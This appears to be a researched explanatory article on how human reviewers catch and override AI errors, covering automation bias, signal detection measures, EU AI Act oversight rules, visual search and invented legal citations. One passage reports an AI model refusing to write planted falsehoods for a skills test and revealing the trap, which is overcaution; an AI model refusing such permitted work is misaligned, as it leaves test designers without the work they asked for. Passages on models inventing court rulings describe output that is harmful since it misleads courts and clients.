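# How people detect and override AI errors

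## What a person who checks an AI's output has to do

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In many workplaces, a person has to approve what the system recommends or produces before it takes effect. Radiologists do this with software that reads scans, and programmers do it with agents that write code. That person is the reviewer, and a decision to reject or change what the AI recommended is an override. The arrangement only helps if reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Before today's AI, researchers studied for decades whether people catch machines' mistakes in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

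*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the result. Suppose a radiologist on a night shift has forty scans in her queue. On the nineteenth, the tool highlights nothing and puts the probability of a bleed at 2%, but a thin layer of blood against the inside of the skull is visible in a handful of the images.

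To correct this error, she has to do four things. First, she has to look at the images that show the blood, including their edges, which she might not do when nothing is highlighted and twenty-one more scans are waiting. Second, she has to notice that something there doesn't fit the tool's result. Third, she has to judge that the tool is wrong. A pale band beside the bone could be blood, but it could also be blur from the patient moving, and a score of 2% from a usually reliable tool is some evidence against blood. Finally, she has to override the tool, which means changing the result and perhaps also phoning the ward and recording why she disagrees.

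A radiologist checking a scan that an AI tool has wrongly marked negative for bleeding can fail at several steps. One never opens the relevant images. Another scrolls through them and sees nothing odd. A third sees the band of blood but attributes it to movement. A fourth is fairly sure it is blood but doesn't want to contradict software that has been right all week. The hospital's log records all four cases as "tool negative, radiologist agreed." A wrong AI output that the reviewer accepts is usually called an undetected error, although the fourth radiologist did detect it. The patient is equally badly off in every case, but the remedies differ. A better display might help someone who looked in the wrong place, but not someone who saw the blood and kept quiet.

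In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze, clicks and heart rate. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks visibly fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Those who missed it all appeared to be reviewing the code, but some had run only generic checks, some had never produced the evidence needed to expose the defect, and some had that evidence on screen and misread it.

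### Four outcomes, and the figures that hide them

The AI is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides, so a reviewed case can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct output stands | Needless override |
| AI wrong | Undetected error | Error caught |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, so it depends only on the bottom row. If a task has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't count as a catch. The catch rate can't be calculated from an ordinary log, because the log records only the column totals, how often the reviewer accepted or overrode the AI, and not whether the AI was right.

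Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and four reviewers each check all 1,000.

| What the reviewer overrides | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| The 50 wrong outputs | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 right outputs | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| 30 wrong and 30 right outputs | 94% | 95% | 60% |

If an AI gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right, a reviewer who overrides only the 50 errors agrees with it 95% of the time, and so does a reviewer who overrides only 50 correct outputs. The agreement rate is therefore close to useless as a sign of whether oversight works. Overall accuracy fails too, because a reviewer who overrides nothing ends up with the same 95% as one who corrects 30 of the errors but spoils 30 correct outputs.

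*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors look at how often people reject or correct an AI's outputs, why they do so, and how long they spend on each review. It adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that someone needs to examine actual cases as well. The catch rate is also inadequate by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything on a yes-or-no task will catch every error. Auditors also need to count needless overrides. Even then, two reviewers can differ because one is better at spotting errors (sensitivity) or because one is more willing to reject outputs (criterion), so auditors need to measure the two separately.

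To get any of these numbers, somebody has to establish which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewer's judgment. An experimenter can plant known errors, but a hospital would have to follow up its patients or pay for a second reading.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and also had to respond to 100 events shown on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was designed to fail on twelve events. It gave no prompt for six of them, and for the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told the participants that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always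 accurate, so it made sense to trust the instruments over the aid.

The group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, but it did much worse on the 12 events where the aid erred. People with the aid handled only about 5.6 of those events correctly, compared with about 11.8 for people without it. A manager who saw only the totals would conclude that the combination of person and machine was working, and would miss the drop in performance in the cases where the person was supposed to be the safeguard.

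The aid led to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't report it. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, so ordinary inattention during a dull task doesn't explain the misses alone. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or even though that information contradicts it. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

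Omission and commission errors are both symptoms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka had been studying it for four years with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher based at NASA Ames. They worried that cockpit automation, which the aviation industry had introduced to reduce human error, would also create new kinds of error. The same distinction applies to a radiologist checking an AI tool's output. If the tool overlooks a bleed and she misses it too because nothing prompted her to look, she has made an omission error. If the tool highlights a harmless speck of calcium as blood and she reports a haemorrhage, she has made a commission error.

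Expertise does not seem to keep people from being misled by an AI's errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

The term "bias" also makes relying on an automated aid sound more foolish than it is. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out that when a system is highly reliable, it is rational to direct attention elsewhere. Skitka's participants did get a higher total score by relying on the aid. Psychologists use a related term, complacency, for poor monitoring of automation. According to Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency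 and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A continuous joystick task or a queue of forty scans can easily produce it.

People can also rely on machines too little. In *Humans and Automation*, a survey of how operators use automated systems, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that could have helped "disuse". Later research on forecasting introduced a more specific idea, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. This aversion leads to the needless overrides in the table of outcomes, but those can also have other causes. Sterz and colleagues mention people who are overconfident in their own ability, and people in badly designed jobs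 who change outputs to feel needed.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the text calls automation bias, and to decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or halt it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone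 acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work.

These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A head-CT tool is a medical device, so the 2028 date would most likely apply to it. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If those systems are meant for public authorities, however, their providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

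The duty about automation bias is to enable checkers to be aware of it, but awareness may do little to reduce it. Skitka's participants knew that their aid was fallible. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because knowing that a machine makes mistakes is not quite the same as knowing that you tend to defer to it, but it does give reason to doubt that brief training would be enough.

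Article 14 also demands that people can oversee the system "effectively", without defining the word. Sterz and colleagues try to supply a definition. On their account the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can really change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
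- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

These fit the radiologist's four steps fairly well. Looking at the right images at four in the morning takes self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Noticing and judging depend on epistemic access. Overriding requires causal power, which people can lack even when they have an official role. The EDPS recounts that when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm.

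A reviewer's intentions matter at every step, and ordinary working conditions can distort them. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues say that requiring reviewers to file a report after each override could have the same effect, because someone who expects to struggle with the explanation may let the output stand. The same rule could also make reviewers more careful, so Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance.

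Sterz and colleagues found most of their conditions in the nearly final 2024 text of Article 14, but they called its list a loose collection of items, some as concrete as a stop button and others very vague. The article mentions automation bias but not exhaustion, low motivation or other biases, which can do as much harm. It also omits understanding the system's input, though a reviewer who misreads the input can hardly judge the output, and it barely covers fitting intentions.

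Their own definition also leaves open how much knowledge is "sufficient" for a reviewer, which depends on the context. A radiologist may have the training, the time and the authority, and still miss the thin layer of blood. The definition doesn't settle whether her epistemic access was insufficient or she was an effective reviewer who made a mistake. The four conditions are a good checklist for designing her job, but a hospital can't use them to work out how many bleeds she misses. Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. That is closer to what a patient would care about, and measuring this requires somebody to find out which of the accepted outputs were wrong.

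## Measuring how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors and another catches 85%. The second may be better at spotting errors, or may just reject more outputs, right or wrong. Signal detection theory is a way to tell which. Psychologists developed it to study how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone, and it works for any yes-or-no judgement based on uncertain evidence.

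### Treating an AI error as a signal

When someone reviews an AI's outputs, an error is the signal, like the tone in a hearing test. Every output leaves the reviewer with some impression that something is wrong, and the theory treats the strength of that impression as a single number. Wrong outputs usually produce higher numbers than right ones, but not always. A correct head-CT result can look odd because the patient moved, and a wrong one can look normal. If someone plotted the numbers for right and wrong outputs separately, they would form two overlapping bell curves.

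Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess; when it is 4, they hardly overlap. The criterion, c, is the point on the scale above which the reviewer overrides. A reviewer who lowers her criterion catches more errors, but she also changes more outputs that were right. To catch more errors without changing more right outputs, she needs a higher d′.

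Both numbers are calculated from the catch rate and the needless override rate, which is the share of the AI's right outputs that the reviewer changes.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(needless override rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(needless override rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A c of 0 means that the reviewer leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting outputs. A positive c means that she wants stronger evidence before she rejects one.

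The reviewer in the earlier example overrode 30 of an AI's 50 wrong outputs and 30 of its 950 right ones. Her catch rate is 60% and her needless override rate is about 3%, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.8. A colleague who catches 85% of the errors but also changes 14% of the right outputs would have the same d′ and a c close to 0. He tells wrong outputs from right ones as well as she does but rejects outputs more readily, so he spoils about 133 right outputs, compared with her 30.

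Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the same formulas to score people who check an AI's draft in a test of workplace skills. A draft contains only a few errors, so candidates often catch all of them or none, and z is infinite for a rate of 100% or 0%. The usual fix is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. Someone who catches five errors out of five then gets a rate of 5.5/6, or 92%. This allows d′ to be calculated, but five errors are still too few to judge anyone's skill well, and Peh and colleagues recommend estimating d′ across several drafts.

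They also had trouble getting the errors into the drafts. When they instructed the AI model to state a falsehood, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the trap to the candidate. They now insert the errors with code after the model has replied. They also place true but surprising statements alongside the errors, to identify candidates who reject anything odd.

Published values of d′ aren't always comparable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats a correct recommendation as the signal and accepting it as a hit. Treating an incorrect recommendation as the signal and rejecting it as a hit would give the same d′ and only flip the sign of c. However, the analysis covers only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, so it omits every case where both independently made the same mistake. Those cases would matter a lot to a hospital, because a radiologist who had made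 the same mistake as the AI would have no reason from her own reading to object.

### How suspicious a reviewer should be

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a reviewer examines an output and thinks it is wrong with probability q. The expected loss from accepting it is q times the loss from an undetected error, and the expected loss from overriding it is (1 − q) times the loss from a needless override. She should override when accepting has the higher expected loss.

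Her odds that the output is wrong, q/(1 − q), have two ingredients. One is the odds before she looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of errors. The other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often a wrong output would give her this impression than a right output would. Multiplying them gives q/(1 − q). Rearranging the comparison of costs, she should override when the likelihood ratio is greater than

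β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a needless override / cost of an undetected error)

For two bell curves of equal width, the best c is the natural logarithm of β, divided by d′. Peh and colleagues use a longer formula that also includes the value of each kind of correct decision. Here, the "cost" of a mistake is how much worse it is than the correct decision in the same case.

Now take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who always sets her criterion in the best place.

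| Prevalence of errors | Cost of an undetected error (needless override = 1) | β | Best c | Catch rate | Needless override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 71% | 7% |

Her ability is the same in every row, but her catch rate falls from 84% to 17% when errors become rare. At that point, a more suspicious review would do more harm than good. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer with a criterion of 0 would catch about 17 errors but spoil about 156 right outputs, leaving roughly 159 mistakes where the AI alone made 20. With the best criterion for equal costs, she would catch only three or four errors and spoil one or two right outputs. About 18 mistakes would remain, so her review would barely help.

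If an undetected error does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, the reviewer's best policy would catch about 14 of the 20 errors but also override about 72 right outputs. About five out of six of her overrides would then be mistaken. A manager might conclude that she was being obstructive, even though her policy minimizes the total expected harm.

A low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer is bad at spotting errors or lazy. A radiologist who catches 17% of an AI tool's errors may see bleeds as well as one who catches 84%, and may have adjusted sensibly to a tool that is nearly always right. Still, if missed bleeds are far worse than false alarms, her criterion is too high and she needs to know that, but she may not need a course on recognising bleeds. People do seem to adjust in this way. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*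 (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatched pairs of faces were rare.

### Inaccurate outputs and unfair ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a general framework for overseeing AI. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and consider how features of the task, the system and the person can affect people's sensitivity to each kind and their readiness to report it. Applying the theory to inaccuracy is straightforward because someone can eventually find out whether an output was correct, for example whether a patient had a bleed. To apply it to unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are unfair.

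Whether a reviewer who flags a hiring tool's shortlist has caught an error or raised a false alarm can depend on which standard of fairness her employer has adopted. For example, a tool could screen 100 women and 100 men, of whom 40 women and 60 men meet the job's requirements, and shortlist 20 women and 30 men, all of them qualified. The shortlist is fair by a standard that compares qualified applicants, since half of each group got through, but unfair by one that compares all applicants, since 20% of the women and 30% of the men got through.

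Even with an agreed standard, a single case often lacks the evidence needed to apply it. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* that unequal treatment is a difference between cases, and an observer may see only one. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that official treats everyone else. Group membership also often correlates with other factors that could explain a decision, such as a rejected tenant's finances. In the hiring example, no individual woman's file would reveal the gap between 20% and 30%. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues assign the job of checking group fairness to people who monitor many decisions over days or weeks, rather than to those who approve decisions one at a time.

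Jakob and colleagues measured how well people detect individual unfair decisions, but they had to define which decisions were fair. The decisions came from a fictional panel of supervisors, not from an AI. In their first study, 247 online participants learned how three performance scores determined whether an employee deserved a pay rise. They practised until they predicted 18 out of 20 decisions correctly. Then they reviewed decisions on 256 borderline cases, now with names and portraits, and flagged those that might be biased. The panel had denied a rise to half of the deserving women and granted one to half of the undeserving men, so a quarter of the decisions were unjust.

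Average d′ was 1.66 and average c was 0.15. A reviewer with exactly those values would flag about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best c would have been about 0.66, so participants flagged decisions more readily than was best for accuracy alone. That was reasonable, because a flag only sent the case for further scrutiny and didn't reverse the decision.

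Participants were also much more willing to flag a denied rise than a granted one, whether or not the decision was fair. Their criterion (c) was about 0.52 lower for denials, while their sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly. Across the first three studies combined, harm had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on the criterion. Giving a man a rise he doesn't deserve violates the standard as much as unfairly denying a woman one, but it has no visible victim. A company that relied on such reviewers would receive more flags for denied rises than for granted ones, including flags on fair denials.

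Stereotypes also shifted the criterion, making participants more inclined to flag decisions that denied women or favoured men. When the researchers reversed the panel's bias in a second study, so that it disadvantaged men, this tendency shrank to almost nothing but did not reverse. People had partly learned the actual pattern but still held some of their original expectations. Jakob and colleagues conclude that the remedy for low sensitivity is training in what to look for, while a criterion that is off calls for correcting people's beliefs about how common discrimination is.

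### When the interface moves the criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the way an AI presents its help changes how much evidence people require. Their 290 participants, recruited online in the UK, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were deliberately misleading. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and ten without.

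Benk and Miller randomly assigned participants to five versions of the task. One group had no AI help. Another saw a yes-or-no recommendation that GPT-4 had generated in advance. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation that included signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation, a design Benk and Miller call "hypothesis-driven". The AI was right 70% of the time.

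The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an AI error, so a lower c means people needed less evidence to report a theme. The group without AI was very cautious about reporting themes, with a baseline c of 1.16.

| Version of the task | Difference in c from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tool | −0.21 |
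| Exploration, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that saw a recommendation had a significantly lower criterion, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the five groups. People who saw a recommendation falsely reported themes more often and overlooked them less often, and an evaluation based on accuracy would not have shown this change. They also decided faster. A decision took 28.9 seconds on average with a recommendation alone and 48.5 seconds in the hypothesis-driven version. In the groups with a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the criterion fell further between the practice rounds and the test.

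Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias that could undermine oversight. The experiment supports calling it hidden better than it supports calling it a bias. The recommendations moved people's c towards 0, which would be the ideal value if half the sets contained their theme and both mistakes were equally bad. The shift's effect on the catch rate is also unclear, because someone who reports themes more readily will more often go along with an AI that wrongly reports one, but will also more often overrule an AI that wrongly reports none. With only ten rounds per phase, each person's d′ is a rough estimate, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that sensitivity was equal.

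The claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices has even weaker support. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. However, these participants were lay people, and showing that knowledge gives no protection would require comparing the size of the shift between people with more knowledge and people with less.

### Some reviewers are more sensitive than others

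Hospitals and police forces tend to treat qualified human reviewers as interchangeable. Face matching, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is a good way to check whether they are, because the right answers are known and many people can take the same test.

Kokje and colleagues gave 94 participants, recruited through German universities, 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. Three blocks included predictions from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. As a group, participants with AI help did not beat the AI alone. However, 40 of the 94 individually beat it in the block where they had no information about its accuracy, and 30 did in the block without AI help. These counts probably overstate how many people are better than the AI. Each block had 48 pairs, of which the AI got three or four wrong, so one or two lucky guesses could give someone a higher score. The scores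 are also percentages of correct answers, which don't separate sensitivity from the criterion.

Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and their abilities varied widely, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). The researchers also compared people's judgements of how alike faces were with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People with high test scores agreed with the systems much more than people with low scores did. Dobolyi advises treating reviewers like AI models, saying "you need to have a measure of how good a person is".

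That advice is sound, but Dobolyi and colleagues measured agreement about similarity, not detection of AI errors, and one may not predict the other. If the best recognisers see faces much as the algorithms do, the same misleading pair might fool both. A police force that hired only top scorers would get reviewers with excellent sensitivity on faces in general, but perhaps a smaller advantage on the pairs its software gets wrong. The force would have to test them on those pairs to find out.

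Sensitivity also depends on more than talent. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What they learned before the task and how the information appeared during it both significantly affected how well they detected errors. A measured d′ therefore applies to a person doing a particular task with a particular screen, and a hospital that changes its software should measure it again.

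### Where the theory misleads

Signal detection theory models the impression an output makes on a reviewer, so it assumes the reviewer looked at it. Suppose a radiologist with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 reads half of her scans properly and approves the other half without opening them. Her catch rate drops from 84% to 42% and her needless override rate from 16% to 8%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.8. She appears worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones and more inclined to approve them, although only the number of scans she opened has changed. More time might fix this, but training in recognising bleeds would not.

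Gaube and colleagues, who also describe monitoring as signal detection, list three conditions for it to succeed: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A failure at any of these can lower d′, and d′ alone doesn't show which condition failed. An experiment with an AI reviewer shows how much the first two matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial summaries against company accounts, which it could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted defects with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The model was the same throughout, and only the amount of evidence it could consult changed. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but the programmers who missed defects because they never ran a revealing test were in a similar position.

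The formula for β also depends on how many times worse an undetected error is than a needless override, and usually nobody has agreed on that ratio. The ideal criterion changes greatly with it. If 2% of outputs are wrong and d′ is 2, the ideal reviewer catches 44% of errors when an undetected error is five times as bad as a needless override. When it is 100 times as bad, she should catch 91% and needlessly change about a quarter of the right outputs. Until a hospital settles on a ratio, it can measure a radiologist's criterion but can't tell whether that criterion is wrong. The radiologist may also be weighing different consequences from the patient's, since an override takes her time and effort. And the ratio may vary from scan to scan, because missing a large bleed that needs surgery is worse than missing a tiny one that needs watching.

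The most problematic assumption is that all wrong outputs belong to one bell curve. Suppose half of an AI's errors are glaring, with a d′ of 4, and the other half look exactly like correct outputs, with a d′ of 0. A reviewer who needlessly overrides 2% of right outputs will catch nearly all the glaring errors and 2% of the others, or about half of all errors. The formulas give her a d′ of 2.05, which predicts that she would catch 85% of errors if she overrode 16% of right outputs. She would actually catch 58%, because she was already catching nearly all the glaring errors and would still catch only 16% of the others.

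## Which AI errors draw attention and which do not

Some AI errors are obvious, while others look exactly like correct output. Psychologists who study visual search, the act of looking for one thing among others, have worked out in some detail why certain things catch the eye. Their experiments used coloured letters, not AI output, but they help explain how a reviewer can spot a typing error at a glance and miss an invented court ruling.

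### Pop-out

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980), Treisman and Gelade showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. Most of the letters were brown Ts and green Xs, and half the cards also contained a target. In one version, the target was any blue letter or any S. In the other, it was a green T. Participants pressed one key if they saw a target and another if they didn't, as fast as they could.

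Response times in this kind of experiment roughly follow a straight line:

response time = a + b × number of items

Here a is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on the number of letters on the card, such as pressing the key, and b is the extra time for each additional letter. When a target was present, b was 3.1 milliseconds for the blue letter or S and 28.7 milliseconds for the green T. With a single letter on the card, the fitted times are 451 milliseconds for the blue letter or S and 427 for the green T, so the green T is no harder to recognise. With 30 letters, the fitted times are 541 and 1,259 milliseconds.

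On a card of green Xs and brown Ts, people find a single blue letter almost equally fast regardless of the letters around it, because nothing else is blue. Psychologists call this pop-out. A green T shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so only the combination is unique. According to Treisman and Gelade's feature integration theory, the visual system registers basic features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but people must attend to items one at a time to work out which features belong to the same object.

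When there was no green T on the card, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds to the search, more than twice as much as when there was one. This would be expected if people check the letters one by one and stop when they find the target, since on average they find it after checking half the letters but must check all of them to be sure it isn't there. Similarly, a reviewer whose AI is usually right usually has to check the whole output to establish that it contains no error.

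People also missed more targets on crowded cards. They overlooked the green T on 8.2% of the cards with 30 letters, compared with 3.8% of the cards with fewer letters. In a second experiment, where the colours and shapes were harder to tell apart, people missed 20.7% of the targets among 36 letters. That figure excludes two people whom the researchers dropped because they did so badly.

Two participants practiced searching for the green T over 1,664 trials. They got faster for about the first half, but their search time still rose with every added letter. Treisman and Gelade allowed that longer practice or different training might help more.

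Searches fall along a continuum rather than into the theory's two kinds, as Wolfe (2021) describes in *Guided Search 6.0*. In his model, basic features guide attention to the most likely items first, and better guidance makes a search more efficient. Finding a digital 2 among digital 5s takes about 43 milliseconds per item, because both digits consist of the same strokes and nothing guides the search. If the searcher knows that the 2 is purple, and only half the digits are purple, she can ignore the others, which halves the time per item. The layout of a scene also guides people. Wolfe (2025) notes in *Visual Search* that someone looking for people in a picture looks along the ground and not in the sky.

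The model also explains why a missed error can look obvious afterwards. People can tell that a line is half a degree off vertical when they attend to it, but a tilted line attracts attention by itself only if it differs from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees. An error can therefore go unnoticed even though anyone who looked straight at it would see it. A manager who sees a bleed on a scan after someone has pointed it out cannot easily judge how careless the radiologist who missed it was.

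### From coloured letters to AI output

Unlike someone searching for a green T, a person reviewing AI output often doesn't know what an error will look like or whether there is one. Errors also have no common visible feature, such as a colour or shape, so an error stands out only if it happens to look different from correct output or departs from what the reviewer expects.

People don't need much expertise to notice a garbled word, a blank cell in a full table or a failed automatic check shown in red, because each looks different from what surrounds it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for instance, did much better when the checks visibly failed.

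Noticing a departure from expectation takes knowledge. A pharmacist would probably stop at a dose ten times too high, but to a layperson it looks like any other number. The pharmacist has to read the number to notice the error, so this isn't pop-out in the strict sense, and her expertise can't protect the patient from errors in lines she skips.

How noticeable something is is also a poor guide to whether it is wrong or how much it matters. A correct statement can stand out because it is surprising, and a misspelt name in a medical report may stand out more than a wrong diagnosis in a well-written sentence.

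Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that language models write fluently whether or not the content is accurate, and that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process. Polish is a reasonable sign of care in a human author, since someone who took the trouble to format the footnotes has probably also read the sources. It is a much weaker sign in a model, because correct formatting takes a model no extra effort.

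### Invented citations

A reference to a court ruling usually gives the names of the parties, the court, the year and a number for finding the text. When a language model invents a ruling, it fills in the same details in the same format. An invented citation among real ones is harder to find than a 2 among 5s, because readers who don't know the case law well can't recognize it even when they look directly at it. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell two things apart is measured by d′, and most readers' d′ for these errors is close to 0 until they look the case up.

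The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the brief without looking up the cases. The problem surfaced when the airline's lawyers couldn't find the rulings.

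Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases of lawyers' filings with AI errors. In some of them, a local firm had filed a brief that another firm drafted, so lawyers at both firms had a chance to notice the errors. Peer reviewers seem to do no better at catching fakes. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers there mainly assess the research and may never open the reference list, so the estimate is better evidence of what they check than of how well they can spot a fake.

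Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill. The total had tripled since the end of December 2025, when it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

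Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, and more AI use or more checking by courts would also raise the total, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers have become three times as careless. More importantly, Charlotin counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share get through.

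Who notices an AI error seems to depend heavily on who has a reason to look for it. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for fake rulings, since finding one can defeat the other side's argument. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case from November 2025 that Charlotin lists, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against an opponent who had no lawyer. The judge remarked that no adversary was capable of pointing out the fakes, and the court had to spend time investigating them itself.

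Knowing that models invent citations helps a reader narrow her search, as knowing that the 2 is purple does in a visual search task. She can't tell which citation is fake, but she can check the citations before the rest of the text. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes two minutes to look up, this takes an hour. She has to check all 30 even after finding a fake, since there could be another. Wolfe mentions that people who have found one target tend to miss a second, a well-known problem in reading medical images.

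Looking up citations catches only one type of error. Hicks describes AI's legal mistakes as ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A weak argument built on real rulings would pass this check, and a reader has to understand the client's position to see what is wrong with it.

### How people rate errors they can see

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments on how serious people think an AI's errors are once they have noticed them. Each experiment had 33 participants from a university pool in Dresden, who played the part of safety auditors. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten images, taken from the front of a train, with people on or near the tracks. An AI had supposedly marked every person it detected with a red patch, but Müller had placed the patches by hand. Participants rated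 how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings in writing.

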